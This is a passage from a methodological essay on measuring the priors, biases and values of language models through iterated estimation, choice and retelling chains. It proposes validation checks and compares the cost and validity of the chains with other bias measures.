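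The gap might still come from the words in the prompt rather than from a belief about who does which job. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, asked nine models to guess the gender of someone who had walked past a place such as a flower shop. Places and other details with feminine associations raised the share of "female" answers from 14% to 35%. Averaged over feminine and masculine details, the effect was 73% as large as when the person shopped there or took part. A control for the lottery design could have the same team repair machines next door to a nursery. If that moved the endpoint as much as looking after children did, the model would be reacting to the word "nursery" more than to the job.

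### What changes for a value

If 46% of cleaners are women, probability theory gives the chance of each possible number of women in a random sample of ten. No such rule links how wrong it is to break a promise to data that a program could draw. The experimenter has to invent one, and what the chain measures depends on which rule they choose.

Researchers could keep the binomial likelihood and ask about approval. For example, the model is told that seven of ten randomly chosen adults approve of assisted dying, and estimates how many of 100 would. Researchers could then compare the chain's endpoint with opinion surveys. But the endpoint would be the model's expectation about public opinion, and a model could estimate 70% approval while always arguing against assisted dying. In the trust chains of Yan and colleagues, GPT-4.1's expectations about other players did help to predict its own decisions.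 Researchers would have to test separately for each value whether a model's expectations about others predict its own position.

A chain of choices comes closer to measuring the model's own priorities. The nearest example, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), measures attitudes to risk. Gemma 2 9B chose between two gambles 3,000 times. The gambles differed in their probabilities of paying $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, the program kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a random one and asked again, without showing the model its earlier choices. If the choices follow the Barker rule, the chain visits each gamble in proportion to its attractiveness to the model.

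The researchers also asked Gemma what sure amount of money it would accept in place of each gamble. The map of its preferences based on its choices was more finely graded than the one based on these direct answers. The researchers then used each map to find a direction in the model's internal activity for adjusting how much risk it took. Pushing the activity along each of the two directions changed Gemma's choices between risky and safe options, so the direct answers also contained useful information.

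To adapt this chain to moral values, a researcher could replace the gambles with moral violations and have the model pick the worse one each time. The Barker rule requires the violations to lie on a single scale, but such a scale may not exist. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models 12 sets of paired violations, such as physical harm against disloyalty. In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. The choice probabilities could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings in only 13 sets. Choices that follow the Barker rule always pass both tests, so the rule could hold exactly in at most 13 sets.

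Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, this ranking did not match the results of any single set. A choice chain that shuffles the order and mixes the examples does the same kind of averaging, so it could also produce a neat ranking that the model never follows.

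The record of the chain's moves can reveal this problem without further queries. Suppose a model judges breaking a promise worse than hurting an animal 80% of the time, hurting an animal worse than burning a flag 80% of the time, and burning a flag worse than breaking a promise 80% of the time. Its chain spends a third of its steps on each violation, as would the chain of a model that finds them equally bad. But it moves from the animal to the promise four times as often as it moves back. If a single scale underlay the choices, the Barker rule would make moves between any two options equally common in both directions, so a lopsided count shows that there is no such scale.

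A chain of retold dilemmas would measure which considerations a model keeps when it relays a moral problem. What it keeps depends heavily on the instruction, and much of the change may be stylistic. In the *Lost Before Translation* chains about personal data, directive phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.1 to 3.1 per 100 words. The final texts contained about one list or similar structure each, while the original had none. A reader could mistake this advisory tone for a moral position.

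No published study appears to have run an estimation chain or a choice chain on moral or political values. Researchers have run retelling chains on political arguments, and a few other experiments resemble these chains. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) follows nine models through dilemmas that worsen over five steps, but each prompt includes the history, so the model sees the starting point at every step. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) has models hold conversations as people with values taken from a survey, and few of these characters' values changed. Such conversations test whether a model can maintain a role, and they provide little evidence about its values outside that role.

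### Checks on the endpoint

Several checks can show whether a chain's endpoint should be called a prior. They are best run in order, because failing an early check can make the later ones pointless. The easiest check is to start chains from one, five and nine women in ten. This detects a model that repeats its data, but not one that always reports the posterior mean.

The researcher can then plant a prior that the chain should recover. For example, they could state in the prompt that women make up 30% of cleaners at the average company in the region, and between 16% and 44% at about two-thirds of companies. This is roughly a Beta(3, 7) prior, so the chains should settle at an average of 30% with a standard deviation of 14 points. A standard deviation of 8 points would suggest that the model reports posterior means, and that its chains without a planted prior are also too narrow. An average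 of 50% would suggest that the model's own expectations still affect its answers.

Cheng and colleagues also checked their method of inferring priors against a known prior, but they used simulated data and no language model. Their check tests only the calculation, while planting a prior in the prompt also tests whether the model uses it. Even so, a model that correctly uses a prior it has just read may not use its own unstated expectations in the same way.

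The next check is to reword the prompt. If chains that ask for the number of women settle at 80%, chains that ask for the number of men should settle at 20%. If they settle at 40% instead, the two results could not come from one prior. Other versions should change the company and the phrasing while avoiding details with gendered associations. This check matters even more for retelling chains. *The PIMMUR Principles* shows that removing a few words about accuracy can change how far a message drifts.

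Changing the temperature should move an estimation chain by a predictable amount. If the model's probabilities match its posterior at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them, and the chains with the Beta(8, 2) prior should settle at 83% instead of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The increase would look like a stronger stereotype, although the prior is the same. The estimates of a model that repeats its data would not change. In retelling chains, a lower temperature may simply make the model copy more closely. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that lowering the temperature reduces distortion when a model translates a text back and forth.

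A model that reasons may calculate the posterior mean, which makes the chain narrower, or it may recognize a sensitive subject and answer more cautiously. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) measured the effect of reasoning on an association test with 15 stereotypes. In the test, a model pairs words about careers or family, for example, with "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall tendency.

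| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI result compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the drop. The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better, because the researchers changed only whether the model reasoned. Reasoning did not have the same effect on neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". It therefore seems to affect social stereotypes in particular, perhaps because developers have trained their models to avoid them. A chain study could include a similar control by asking about the share of red cars in a car park. If reasoning narrowed both chains but moved only the women's share toward 50%, the answers would depend on the subject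 as well as on the arithmetic.

The last and most demanding check is to predict new answers. The researcher could show the model 3 women among 5 cleaners, 12 among 20 and 24 among 40, all 60%. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, the average answers should be 73%, 67% and 64%, and their standard deviation should fall from 11 percentage points to 7. A model that repeats the data would answer 60% each time. The prior would be more useful if it also predicted a different kind of behaviour, such as which of two equally qualified people the model recommends for a cleaning job.

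### Loss along the chain and loss in one message

When a consideration disappears from a retold dilemma, the researcher needs to know whether a single summary would have lost it too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) develops controls for this kind of problem. Models played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In the basic chain, each of eight agents played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based only on the previous note and its own game.

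Liu compared this chain with three other arrangements, each changing one thing. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 in the last four games, on the ten games where the chain lost the most.

| Who plays | What reaches the next game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its full memory | 4.24 |
| A new agent each time | The full record of earlier games | 4.29 |
| A new agent each time | A short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
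| A new agent each time | A short note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Condensing the record into one short note lost 0.82 points, and writing each note from the last one lost another 1.82. Liu picked these ten games for their large losses, so the results for all 56 games better indicate the typical size of the effect. Across all 56, writing from the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost. Asking for a revised note or a more structured one barely helped.

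A study of retold dilemmas could use the same controls. In one condition, the model would summarize the original dilemma once, at the length the chain's texts eventually reach. In another, every writer would see the original and all earlier versions but pass on only a short text. Suppose the dilemma sets a duty to a friend against a duty to the public. If the single summary omits the friend as often as the ordinary chain does, the model drops that consideration whenever space is short. If the friend disappears only when each writer sees just the last version, small changes must be building up along the chain.

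An estimation chain is meant to lose its starting information, but the researcher can still study single answers separately from the effect of repetition. A sample of ten people can include anywhere from zero to ten women, so there are only 11 possible prompts. The researcher could send each prompt 100 times, record the answers and calculate where a chain would settle. An actual chain should settle in the same place. If it doesn't, the program may have an error, or the chain may not have run long enough.

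### Cost and validity

This calculation also requires fewer calls to the model than running the chains. For one occupation, running 100 chains of 12 steps from each of three starting points takes 3,600 calls, while the 11 prompts take 1,100. The separate answers also show directly whether the model samples, repeats or averages. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities might need only 11 calls. Running chains is more useful when there are too many possible prompts to list, as with texts or gambles.

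Other measures of bias can require even fewer model calls. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave a model all the statements of a political questionnaire in a single call.

| Method | Typical cost | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 1 call per questionnaire | Stated agreement or disagreement |
| Word probabilities | 1 pass through the model per prompt | The probability of each listed answer |
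| Association test | 50 calls per stereotype | A score from −1 to 1 |
| Estimation chain | 3,600 calls per occupation | A distribution of expected shares |

All eight models that Löhr and colleagues tested gave left-leaning and socially libertarian answers, but the answers could depend on the language of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed its position when told in English to answer as a French speaker, but it moved by more than 0.2 toward the right and toward authority when it received the questions in French. The models' usual answers were 0.25 to 0.92 from the centre on these scales. The researchers call this shift an implicit stereotype, although translation can also change what a statement means, and they had only some of the translations checked.

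When researchers can get word probabilities, using them is much more efficient than sampling. In Che and colleagues' study, one pass through LLaDA predicted the gender of its characters almost as well as writing 120 stories, which took 11,520 passes. The two methods' rankings of 60 occupations correlated at 0.97. But a model may put women in 66% of its stories about managers without estimating that 66% of real managers are women. Using word probabilities can also be impractical with chat models. Chen and colleagues measured pronoun probabilities only in base models because the chat versions gave almost no probability to a pronoun at the point being measured.

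Scores from association tests can't be compared with official figures. A score of 0.5 for careers and family shows that the model leans toward the stereotype, but not whether its estimate of the share of engineers who are men would be 55% or 95%. Some of the test words also have other meanings. Apsel and Jones suggest that this is why reasoning had so little effect on the skin-tone test, where "dark" and "light" have associations unrelated to people.

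An estimation chain produces estimates in the same units as the official figures and also shows how uncertain the model is. However, the model must always give a number, even when it has no evidence for one. Cheng and colleagues found that when the right answer was "unknown", Gemma 3 1B often gave similar probabilities to the stereotyped answer and its opposite. A chain might settle near 50% for such a model, which would make the model look unbiased when it was only guessing.

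It is also unclear how much an indirect method adds. People's implicit and explicit attitudes often differ, but *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch urban youth language, found that implicit and explicit measures agreed more closely in models than in people. If a direct question about cleaners gives the same share as a chain and predicts the model's hiring recommendations equally well, the researcher does not need the other 3,599 calls.
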